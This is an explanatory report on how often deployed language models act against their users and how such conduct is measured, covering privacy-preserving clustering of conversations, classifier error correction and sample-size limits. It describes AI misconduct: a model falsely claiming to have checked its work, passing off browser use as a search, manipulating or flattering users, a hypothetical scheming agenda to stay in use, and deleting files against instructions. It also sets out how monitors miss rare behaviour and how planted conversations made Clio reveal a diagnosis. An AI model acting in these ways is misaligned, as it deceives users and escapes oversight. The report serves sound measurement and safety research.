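# Real-world usage evidence on how often language models act against their users

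## What counts as acting against a user, and who can count it

Language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer questions, draft documents and carry out tasks on request. Well over a billion people use them, mostly through chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. A model acts against a user when it works against that person's interests or instructions, whether or not it intends to. It may do so by deceiving, manipulating, threatening or overriding them. Researchers can provoke such conduct in laboratory tests, but these show what a model does under conditions the researchers chose. Evidence of how often it happens to ordinary users comes from records of ordinary use, such as conversations, ratings, complaints and logs of what a model did on someone's computer.

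Models have handled many billions of conversations, and almost none of those that have come to light show a model pursuing its own aims against the user. Some people infer that current models have no such aims. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, blogging as agarriga in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, argued that models are not yet clever enough to hide plotting in the reasoning they write before they answer, and that nobody has seen them plot there to take over the world. Transformer reported in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that he was convinced enough to leave his job in AI safety. Even *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay first written for staff at Anthropic, describes most current models as "pretty well aligned". Critics reply mainly that today's models are too weak for their good behavior to tell us much about stronger ones. But the scarcity of known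 cases also depends on what people searched for and how much they could see.

### Five kinds of conduct

Suppose Dana, who runs a bakery, uploads sixty invoices to a chatbot and asks for the total. The model answers $41,300, but the correct total is $43,100. If nothing the model had read or worked out contradicted its answer, this is an honest error. It may cost Dana money, but a count of models acting against users should leave it out. Anyone with the transcript can find the mistake by adding up the invoices, but it is harder to tell whether the mistake was honest.

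If the total is right but the model says it checked every invoice against Dana's bank statement, when the log of its actions shows that it opened twelve of the sixty, it has deceived her about its own work. It could also deceive her about what it knows, by confidently citing a tax rule after concluding in its reasoning that it could find no such rule. A reader can recognize such deception when the transcript includes the log or reasoning that contradicts the model's claim. Without that evidence, it looks just like an error. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a real case, which it calls calculator hacking, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator and presented the action as a search. Someone who saw only the finished answer would have had no reason to suspect this. OpenAI also warns that it may miss some bad behavior if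 future models write less legible reasoning.

Dana mentions that she may hand the books to an accountant. The model might send a hostile reply, such as that she is too stupid to run a business, or a manipulative one, such as that an accountant would only let her down and that no one else understands her as it does. Open insults and threats are the easiest conduct to spot because the wording is explicit. The subtler manipulation takes judgment to identify, and two careful readers might well disagree about it.

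After one bad week, Dana decides that her brother is stealing from the till. The model tells her she is obviously right and drafts a message accusing him, which she sends. She asked for all of this and was pleased with it, but if her brother took nothing, the model's agreement was harmful. Researchers use the term sycophancy for the general tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. The transcript shows that the model agreed, but the harm can't be confirmed from it because it doesn't show whether the brother stole or what he did when the message arrived. Anthropic faced this limit when it searched real conversations for signs that Claude was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Its researchers could see only snapshots, so they measured whether a conversation was of a kind that could do such harm, and could not confirm that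 the harm occurred.

Finally, suppose the model has acquired the aim of staying in use. Over several months it recommends, always for a sensible-sounding reason, that Dana keep her records in a layout that only the model can easily read. This is a hidden agenda, technically called scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) defines it as "the covert pursuit of misaligned goals by AI systems". The definition quoted in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on scheming, also requires the pursuit to be strategic. None of the replies to Dana would look wrong on its own. To detect the agenda, an investigator would need the whole run of conversations, a passage of reasoning where the model stated the aim, or an experiment testing whether changing the model's incentives also changed its advice. A transcript can hardly ever rule out a hidden agenda, though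 it can occasionally reveal one.

An overridden instruction can fall into any of these categories. Say Dana tells a model to leave last year's folder alone and the model deletes it. It may have misread her. It may have deleted the folder to finish sooner and then told her the files were never there, or it may have been pursuing an aim of its own. The log will show the deletion in every case, but it may not show the reason.

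Whether someone calls today's models aligned can depend on which kind of conduct they have in mind. Garriga-Alonso relies heavily on the absence of plotting. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, focuses on models that try to appear to have done a task well, possibly at the expense of other objectives. The essay expresses doubt that this amounts to coherent misaligned goals or intentional sabotage, so the two are closer on hidden agendas than their titles suggest. Much of their disagreement is about how much overstating its work should count against a model.

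### Turns, conversations, users and weeks

Developers call the real conversations and tasks that a released model handles its production traffic. There is too much of it for people to read. If each person read one conversation a minute for eight hours a day, a service with 100 million daily conversations would need about 208,000 readers. Developers instead use classifiers, which are automatic labelers that decide whether a message or conversation belongs in a given category. A classifier is now usually a language model with written instructions. Many of the categories are innocuous. For example, OpenAI used a classifier to sort users' messages into 53 types of use for *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Classifiers can also pick out replies in which a model lied about its tools, but they make mistakes, and when the behavior is rare, the mistakes can outnumber the true cases.

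A classifier produces a count of cases, and turning that count into a rate requires a denominator, such as the total number of turns, conversations or users checked. A turn, the smallest unit, is one message by the user or one reply by the model, and a conversation has one or more of each. A rate per user is the share of users who met at least one case, usually over a period such as a week. OpenAI reports rates of misbehavior per message, while Anthropic reports harmful influence per conversation, and comparing the two directly can be badly misleading. For example, if one reply in 10,000 contains a lie and every conversation has five replies, the share of conversations containing a lie is between one in 10,000, if a model that lies once lies in all five replies, and one in 2,000, if no two lies fall in the same conversation.

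Conversions to larger units work the same way. If one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong on a service that handles 100 million conversations a day, there are 10,000 cases a day, or 70,000 a week. If 350 million people used the service that week and had two conversations each, at most one user in 5,000 met a case. For someone who has 1,000 conversations in a year, each has a 0.9999 chance of going well. If the conversations are independent, the chance that all of them go well is 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.905, so this person has roughly a 10% chance of meeting at least one case during the year. Headlines reporting 10,000 cases a day and 0.01% of conversations could both describe this service accurately.

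The 10% figure assumes that conversations are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that. In Anthropic's sample, about 9.5% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had some potential to distort the user's judgment, compared with almost none of those on software development. The cases most often involved people who repeatedly sought guidance on personal and emotionally charged decisions, and they were more likely when the user showed signs of vulnerability. A programmer and someone going through a divorce may therefore face very different risks, even if each has 1,000 conversations a year.

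Bunching of this sort greatly changes a user's chance of meeting a case, even if the total number of cases stays the same. Suppose the overall rate is one in 10,000, each user has 1,000 conversations a year, and all the cases fall on 1% of users. Those users can expect ten bad conversations a year, or one in every 100, and everyone else has none. The chance that a randomly chosen user meets a case in a year is then about 1%, compared with about 10% if the cases were spread randomly across users. Anthropic concedes that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that build up over time, which is where bunched cases would show.

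### How much use there is

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September 2026 in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). OpenAI's adoption statistics define a weekly user as anyone who has written to ChatGPT in the past seven days, so one message is enough. Google announced in August that Gemini had passed 1 billion monthly users, in *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Gemini's weekly audience is smaller than that, because a monthly count includes people who use the app only once that month. Claude has fewer users than either. PYMNTS, in *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape*, repeated a second-hand figure of 56 million monthly users for the second quarter of 2026.

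The number of messages is harder to estimate than the number of users. By mid-2025, some 700 million weekly users were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's summary *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. That is about 3.6 messages a day for each weekly user. At the same ratio, 1.2 billion users would send about 4.3 billion a day, but this is a rough guess. OpenAI found that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at the start, which would raise the total, while new users keep arriving and lower the average.

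At volumes like these, even very rare behavior matters. OpenAI does not expect its method of forecasting misbehavior to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At the 2025 volume, a behavior occurring at that rate would have happened about 12,500 times a day.

Chatbots account for only part of the traffic. Businesses also build models into their own products through a programming interface, or API. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's API handled nearly 32 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) a minute by late October 2026, 40% more than three months earlier. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day, but it can't be reliably converted into a number of conversations, because one long contract can use as many tokens as hundreds of short chats. Agents, which are models that edit files and run commands as well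 as write replies, add more traffic. The Chinese portal Sina (新浪网) reported in *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) that ChatGPT Work and the coding agent Codex had more than 35 million weekly users, and that 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products.

### Who holds the data

Developers see far more than anyone else, but not everything. OpenAI drew its misbehavior rates from about 1.3 million conversations with users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Users who refuse may differ from those who agree in ways the rates don't reflect. Anthropic keeps Claude.ai conversations for only a limited period, so it has to study longer trends in the smaller set of conversations that users chose to rate. Researchers at these companies also may not read the conversations they study. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* summarizes a study of 1.5 million conversations,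 *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), in which automated tools sorted the messages and no researcher read them.

Business traffic is less open to study. *Clio* (2024) describes an Anthropic tool that groups conversations by topic and shows analysts only the groups. Anthropic runs it on some API traffic for safety investigations, restricts the results to authorized staff, and excludes certain accounts, including trusted organizations with zero-retention agreements, under which the developer keeps no copy of the conversations. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026) that in September 2026 OpenAI announced Private Intelligence, a service that allows safety review without storing content. Not storing conversations protects customers, but it also means that nobody can re-examine them later with a better classifier.

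A business that deploys a model may have evidence that the model's developer lacks. A shop that uses a model for its help desk can keep the transcripts, and it also knows whether the customer got the refund that the model promised. But each business sees only its own conversations. If the model acted against the user in one of every 10,000 conversations, a shop with 50,000 help-desk conversations a year would expect five cases, which are too few to estimate the rate well and easy to dismiss as bad luck.

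Outside researchers work mostly with what others release. OpenAI publishes regularly updated statistics under the name Signals, and *Signals individual data* breaks down a sample of messages by topic, purpose, region and age group. These figures describe what people ask for but reveal very little about how the model behaved, and they exclude enterprise accounts and Codex. For the text of conversations, researchers can use chats that users donate and public collections such as WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, though Anthropic points out that these collections capture only specific contexts and uses.

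OpenAI tested how much less accurate forecasts of model misbehavior are when they use public chats instead of private ones. It gave new models the openings of real past conversations, recorded how often they misbehaved in reply, and compared the result with the rate in real use. Forecasts from recent private traffic were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44, and were often within about a factor of three of the true rate. An outsider could use forecasts this accurate to tell a common problem from a rare one, but perhaps not to notice that a problem had doubled. Only the developer could have made this comparison, because it required the private data.

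Regulators don't run these services, so they see conversations when a user attaches them to a complaint or when a company hands over records, willingly or under a legal demand. To calculate a rate, they also depend on the company for the denominator.

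## How private conversations are turned into aggregate statistics

Anthropic's Clio, which the company renamed Anthropic Insights in 2026, is the best documented of the tools that let developers study conversations without reading them. Anthropic built it mainly to learn what people use Claude for, and the rules that protect users' privacy limit what it can reveal about rare misbehavior by Claude.

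### From conversations to clusters

A Clio run starts with a sample of conversations. To study general use, Anthropic randomly selected a million conversations from eight days in October 2024, all from the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai. To compare languages, it instead sampled Claude's replies, then kept the latest sampled reply from each conversation and everything before it. Conversations with more replies are more likely to enter this second kind of sample, so behavior that mostly appears in long conversations would look more common than it is. Analysts can also narrow a sample with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a conversation concerns US politics.

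A small model then reads each conversation and answers set questions about it. Anthropic calls the answers facets, and they include the language, a score from 1 to 5 for how concerning the conversation is, and a summary of what the user wanted in at most two sentences. The model is instructed to leave out names, places and other identifying details. For Dana, the baker with sixty invoices, the summary might say that the user asked for help adding up a small business's invoices. It would not record whether the model she was using lied about checking them.

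Another program converts each summary into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding. Each list can be treated as a point in space, with summaries of similar meaning close together. An algorithm called k-means sorts the points into k clusters. It places k centers, assigns each point to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters barely change. The analyst chooses k, which can be many thousands. The algorithm puts every conversation in a cluster, even if it fits none of them well. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could help people who run many accounts work out how much they can do before their activity forms its own cluster.

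A larger model names and describes each cluster after reading 50 summaries from inside it and 50 from just outside. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. A model acting as a privacy auditor then scores each description from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2 because they could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization. Finally, Claude groups similar clusters under broader headings, then groups those headings, until analysts have a few dozen to browse. Dana's conversation might end up in a cluster about bookkeeping, under a heading about business. Anthropic estimated that running Clio costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

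### How far to trust the clusters

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the correct category out of 20, compared with 5% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 84% on a second set about topics such as making illegal drugs. People who checked real conversations judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate and found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in their cluster. The automated auditor found private information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, in 1.5% of the summaries and in none of the final cluster descriptions. The auditor had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

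The accuracy figures are about topics, though, which are easier to judge than conduct. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing them for questions about how the model behaved, because the original tests did not cover such questions. It also describes a tendency to assume the worst. If researchers ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one, however small, and a cluster description can turn simple agreement with the user into "uncritical sycophancy". The instructions for naming clusters add to this by slightly favoring names that clearly describe harm. Two runs on the same data also produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore strongly advises against treating the size of a cluster as a measure of how often a behavior occurs. A large Clio cluster labeled as manipulation would still be a good reason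 to investigate.

### Uses in safety work

Anthropic's safety staff use a different version of Clio that has no minimum cluster size or privacy audit and lets them trace results to individual accounts. With it, they found a spam operation in which a network of accounts generated search-engine keywords on one topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. They also found accounts sharing one elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude.

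When Claude became able to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic clustered a large sample of conversations where Claude used one, to look for problems nobody had predicted. Anthropic did the same with political conversations before that year's US elections.

Anthropic has also used Clio to find mistakes in its safety classifiers. It compared each cluster's average concern score with the share of that cluster's conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and staff examined the clusters where they didn't. The classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with résumés and statistics for Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text and had flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes.

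The abuse Anthropic reports finding this way was committed by users, not by the model. The same comparison could reveal errors in a classifier that detects deception by the model, but someone would first have to write a question about the model's conduct and check Claude's answers to it.

### Why rare failures disappear

The Clio paper doesn't give its minimum cluster sizes. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study that used Clio, counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, in a sample of one million. Suppose a model threatens the user in one of every 100,000 conversations, or 1,000 times a day on a service with 100 million daily conversations. A random sample of one million would contain about ten threats, which is below that minimum. Only about one sample in twelve would contain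 15 or more. The other samples' results would omit the category, and a reader could not tell whether the model had threatened ten people or nobody.

The minimum number of accounts can hide cases even when there are plenty of conversations. If the sample contained 40 manipulative conversations, all with the same three lonely users, they would meet the minimum for conversations but not the minimum for accounts. The rule is reasonable because a description of what three people told a chatbot might well identify them, but it is most likely to hide harms concentrated in a few vulnerable people.

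Because the minimums are fixed numbers, a larger sample can reveal rarer behavior. Ten million conversations would contain about 100 of the threats, and analyzing them would cost under $5,000 at Anthropic's 2024 estimate. But published research seems to be moving toward smaller samples. The samples Anthropic prepared for outside researchers in 2026 had about 250,000 conversations each, so 15 cases would be a rate of about one in 17,000. Anthropic also plans to raise its minimums substantially. If it raised them to 100, a behavior would have to occur in at least one in 2,500 conversations to appear in a sample of that size.

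Clustering can also hide behavior that is common enough to pass any of these minimums. Suppose the model falsely claims to have checked its work in one conversation in 5,000, or 200 in a million. Clio usually groups conversations by what the user asked for, so Dana's case would be grouped with thousands of ordinary bookkeeping conversations, another with legal questions and a third with requests for code. None of the cluster names would mention lying. Removing the minimums would not help, so the safety version has the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviors and cannot prove that a behavior is absent.

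### Counting with labels chosen in advance

The other main approach is to decide what to count before analyzing the conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2025 study in which nobody read the messages, used this approach. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) describe its safeguards in *CLIOPATRA*: a program stripped out identifying details, five classifiers assigned labels from fixed lists, and OpenAI published only results that covered at least 100 users.

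Those labels described how people used ChatGPT, but labels could also mark conversations in which the model threatened the user or made a false claim about its own work. The 200 false claims that clustering would scatter among bookkeeping, law and code would then be counted together. A total reveals less about individuals than a written description of the same conversations, so there is less reason to suppress a small total. Publishers may suppress it anyway, and OpenAI's 100-user rule would have hidden the ten threats in the earlier example. Readers can sometimes recover a suppressed number by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, 70% of a cluster of 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29% showed medium, so the one remaining conversation must have shown high frustration.

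A classifier counts only what someone has thought to define. Calculator hacking, in which a model passed off its use of a browser as a search, probably had no label until someone noticed it. Clustering is better at finding unexpected behavior, provided that the behavior is common and appears in the summaries. Anthropic now recommends using classifiers to measure how often something happens and open-ended clusters to see what the cases are like. Its study of how conversations distort users' beliefs, values and actions also used Clio.

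### An attack on Clio, and the reply

Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions, which an attacker can subvert. Annamalai and colleagues built a local copy of Clio and gave it 1,000 real conversations from a public collection, plus an artificial one in which a patient discussed an illness. They assumed an attacker who knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom. The attacker planted conversations designed to fall in the same cluster as the patient's and to make the model that describes clusters reveal the diagnosis.

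With Claude models running the copy, the attack found the right diagnosis for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for an educated guess from the known facts. A more cautious version gave an answer for only 17% of patients but was right every time. The attack became much less effective as the pool of conversations grew, succeeding for 2% of patients when the pool held 100,000 conversations and the attacker knew five symptoms. Clio's automated auditor, which the researchers tested separately, flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions that had revealed a diagnosis and gave more than half of them the top privacy score.

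Anthropic told the researchers that the class of attack was a risk and that it was exploring better filters. In its August 2026 appendix, it is less concerned about planted conversations, arguing that attackers would not know when it was sampling or what question it was asking, and that their conversations would have to be randomly sampled and then pass human review. Anthropic also gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to examine the cluster descriptions it was about to publish. They could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, so Anthropic plans to raise its minimums. Annamalai and colleagues respond that the audit did not consider an attacker who could plant conversations, and that the outside researchers, or people they know, might learn a study's design in advance.

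Anthropic makes the stronger case about the risk to any one person. If it sampled 250,000 conversations from 100 million, an attacker would have to plant 400 on average to get one into the sample, and the target's own conversation would be left out 399 times in 400. But the researchers are more convincing about the auditor. Anthropic relied on an automated auditor of the same kind when it found no private information in the final descriptions, so that finding is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2024.

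### Privacy with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy is a guarantee that doesn't depend on a model's obedience. The idea is that adding or removing any one conversation should barely change what gets published. Let M be a method with some randomness in it, and let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that differ by one conversation. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set E of possible outputs,

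Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for failure. If δ is negligible, including Dana's conversation can make any published result at most about 11% more likely when ε is 0.1, but up to about 55 times as likely when ε is 4.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Clio with this guarantee, built by Google researchers. (Kairouz, one of the three who attacked Clio, is also an author.) Urania finds cluster centers with a randomized form of k-means, adds random noise to each cluster's size, and skips any cluster whose noisy size is too small. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the cluster's description from the top keywords alone.

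Urania's privacy protections remove detail from the results. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of chats and checked how many of the topics found by a simplified Clio also appeared in Urania's descriptions. It captured 91% of them with no noise, 72% at the loosest privacy setting and 8% at the strictest, where the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strictest setting had a total ε of at least 4. When a model compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversations, it usually rated Urania's higher, so the main loss seems to be topics that disappear altogether. Liu and colleagues suspect that some types of conversation drop out systematically, but could not tell which.

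The guarantee distorts a simple count much less. If a developer publishes one total, such as the number of conversations containing a threat, a single conversation can change it by at most one. With ε set to 1, the kind of noise Urania uses would typically shift the total by one or two, and a true count of 10 would come out between 7 and 13 about 97% of the time. A developer can therefore count a known rare behavior under strong privacy, even though discovering an unknown one is hard. However, Urania protects single conversations, and a person may have hundreds. Hiding everything one user did would take more noise, especially if a few users account for most of the cases.

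Google has since applied Urania to real requests to make and edit images, as *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports. *SHIP* (2026) describes a newer method with the same kind of guarantee.

### Public conversations and outside access

Researchers can avoid these trade-offs by using conversations that people agreed to make public. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who consented to having their chats collected anonymously. They gathered a million conversations with more than 2.5 million turns, along with users' countries and scrambled internet addresses. Anyone can read the conversations, so researchers can check a suspected lie against the text, and others can dispute their judgment.

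WildChat is limited in how well it represents ordinary use. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), which analyzes the original WildChat, notes that it ends in May 2024 and mostly records GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, models that are now long out of date. Its users knew they were sharing their chats, and when Anthropic ran Clio on the collection, it found that a large share of the requests were for image-generator prompts.

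A later version runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in its daily traffic and uses only the conversations from before September 2024, to exclude activity that wasn't really conversation. After initial cleaning, the later version had about 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. That is 1.4 per address, so it can show very little about harm that builds up over many conversations with one person. It is also too small to study very rare behavior, since a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations would appear about 25 times.

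In August 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a way for outsiders to study current usage. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, each wrote questions to run through Clio on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. They saw the resulting categories and percentages but not the conversations. Anthropic could review their work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and material that might help people break its rules. It altered or removed fewer than 5% of the categories in each study and published the data the teams received. The company believes these were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data.

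None of the three teams set out to measure how often Claude acts against its users. Stanford came closest by asking where collaboration with Claude breaks down, and found that friction was common and often useful. Oxford studied how people feel during conversations, and METR studied how much time Claude saves programmers. A team that wanted to measure deception would also struggle to confirm that its questions worked on real Claude traffic. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations and check Claude's answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real traffic. Anthropic withheld all of Oxford's results for one question because it strongly suspected that the wording had misled the tool, though nobody could read the conversations to confirm this.

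## How rates are estimated from imperfect classifiers and finite samples

A classifier that makes mistakes can still give a usable rate if researchers know how often it makes them. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases. It depends on both the classifier and how common the behavior is, so it can be very low for rare behavior even when the classifier is excellent.

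### From the true rate to the measured rate

Let p be the true rate. A share p of replies are true cases, and the classifier flags most of them. The remaining 1 − p are non-cases, and it wrongly flags a few of those. Adding the two kinds of flag gives

measured rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p).

Suppose a model lies about its own work in one reply in 10,000, and a classifier looks for these lies with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. In a million replies, it would produce roughly these counts:

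| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other replies | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,090 | 998,910 | 1,000,000 |

Suppose a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity screens one million conversations, 100 of which are true cases. The measured rate would be about 0.109%, eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flags would be correct. Raising the sensitivity to 100% would add only ten flags. Raising the specificity to 99.99% would remove 900 false flags, lowering the measured rate to 0.019% and raising the precision to 47%.

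Pinterest, the image-sharing service, has the same problem when it estimates each day what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the classifier wrongly flags another 0.1%, about half of the flags are false. Pinterest therefore writes its classifier's instructions mainly to avoid false flags, while keeping sensitivity above a set level. Because false flags inflate the estimate when violations are rare, its staff also recheck any sudden rise before trusting it.

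When a behavior is common, missed cases outnumber false flags, so the raw rate understates the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the two errors cancel when the true rate equals (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). For the classifier above, that is about 1%, so its raw rates would overstate rarer behavior and understate more common behavior.

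### Working backward to the true rate

Solving the equation for p gives

p = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Epidemiologists still use it, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* describes, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language models that grade other models. In the example, dividing 0.00009 by 0.899 recovers the true rate of one in 10,000.

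That works because the example assumes exact values for sensitivity and specificity. In practice, people have to estimate both by labeling a set of replies by hand and comparing their labels with the classifier's. If they label 10,000 honest replies, they should find about ten false flags, but they could easily find six or fourteen by chance. Six would make the corrected rate more than five times too high, and fourteen would make it negative. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of models that recommend products or films that aren't in the catalog, three of the four corrected rates for one catalog were negative. The specificity estimate for that catalog was based on only three labeled items.

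Lee and colleagues give an approximate formula for the variance of the corrected rate. If n is the number of replies the classifier graded, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of hand-labeled non-cases and cases, the variance is

[measured × (1 − measured) / n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / n₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / n₁] / J²,

where J is sensitivity + specificity − 1. When p is tiny, the third term almost vanishes and the second usually dominates, because n₀ is much smaller than n. In one of their examples, where the measured rate is 30%, about 200 labeled replies give a confidence interval less than ten percentage points wide. But an interval that wide is useless for a rate of 0.01%. To estimate the rate of lies to within half its true value either way, people would need to label about 1.9 million honest replies, even if the classifier graded unlimited traffic.

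Dividing by J² also causes problems when J is close to zero. If J is zero, the classifier flags true cases and non-cases equally often, so its flags provide no information and the formula divides by zero. As J approaches zero, small errors in the labels produce large errors in the estimated rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the corrected rate can then be further from the truth, on average, than the raw one.

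Fiedler also tested the effect of calibrating a classifier on one model's replies and reusing that calibration for another's. Two graders marked answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Reusing one calibration for both models could make the better model appear worse with high statistical confidence. A developer could make the same mistake when comparing how often a new model and an old one deceive users. If the new model's lies are subtler, the classifier's sensitivity falls, and the old calibration would make the new model look more honest than it is.

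Even if the specificity is unknown, p is at most the measured rate divided by the sensitivity, or 0.121% in the example, because correctly flagged cases can't outnumber all the flags. A low measured rate is therefore good evidence that a behavior is rare, if the classifier is known to be sensitive.

A low measured rate is close to worthless as evidence of a low true rate if the classifier misses most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that an automated grader of agents that carry out transactions for customers caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one part of the study the grader flagged nothing, so there was no positive rate to correct for missed defects. If such a grader flagged 10% of turns, the true rate could be around 50%. The paper treats this as a rough illustration, because a grader that recognizes a fifth of the kinds of defect doesn't necessarily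 catch a fifth of the defective turns.

Pinterest normally reports its raw rate. It applies the correction when the false-flag rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the classifier's disagreement with human reviewers approaches the smallest change Pinterest wants to detect. OpenAI's published misbehavior rates are also uncorrected.

### Human review, repeated grading and screening

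The most direct correction is to have people read the flagged replies. In the example, they would read 1,090, discard the 1,000 false flags and keep 90. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity gives the correct figure of 100 lies in a million replies. This method doesn't require knowing the specificity, so it takes far less work than labeling 1.9 million honest replies. But someone must read private conversations, which the developers' own privacy rules often forbid.

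Reviewers make mistakes too. If they wrongly accepted 5% of the false flags, they would report 140 lies instead of 90. They may also defer to the classifier. The labeling form for *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the automated verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this pulled people's answers toward that verdict.

Reading the flagged replies also doesn't find the ten lies the classifier missed. They are among almost a million unflagged replies, so someone who read 10,000 of those at random would probably find none. Estimates of sensitivity therefore tend to rely on cases that people wrote themselves or already knew about, and these may be easier to spot than the ones nobody has found.

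Developers can also grade each reply three times and take the majority verdict. If the errors were independent, this would raise sensitivity from 90% to 97% and cut false flags from 1,000 to about three. But the same model reading the same ambiguous reply will often make the same mistake. If a tenth of the false flags recurred every time, about 100 would remain and precision would be roughly 49%. Using different models as graders should help, since their mistakes are less likely to coincide. At Pinterest, a majority vote of three language models had both higher sensitivity and fewer false flags than a typical single model.

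Screening saves money by using a cheap classifier to decide which replies an expensive one will grade. Suppose the cheap one passes on 80% of the lies and 1% of the honest replies. The expensive one then has to grade only about 10,000 replies in a million. If their errors are independent, it flags 72 lies and about ten honest replies, so precision rises to 88%. However, 28 of the 100 lies now go unflagged, compared with ten if the expensive classifier graded every reply. The cheap classifier screens out twenty of those 28, so no later classifier or human reviewer can catch them. A developer that reports only the second classifier's sensitivity therefore overstates the sensitivity of the whole system.

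### What a finite sample can rule out

Even a perfect classifier can only count the cases in its sample. If the true rate is p and the sampled conversations are independent, the chance of finding no cases in n conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a sample contains no cases, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

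If someone checks 100,000 conversations and finds no threats, the true rate could still be as high as three in 100,000. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, there could be up to 3,000 threats a day. If the classifier is imperfect, the upper bound on the rate is 3/n divided by the classifier's sensitivity, where n is the number of conversations checked. With a classifier that catches one threat in five, there could be up to 15,000 threats a day.

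OpenAI used a more demanding version of this reasoning to decide how common a new kind of misbehavior would have to be for the company to be confident of noticing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the calculation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the technical paper on OpenAI's forecasting method. They registered its rules before looking at the results. They assumed that their automated audit would notice any new behavior that appeared at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. They wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold, which, divided equally among ten types, allows a 0.5% chance of missing each one.

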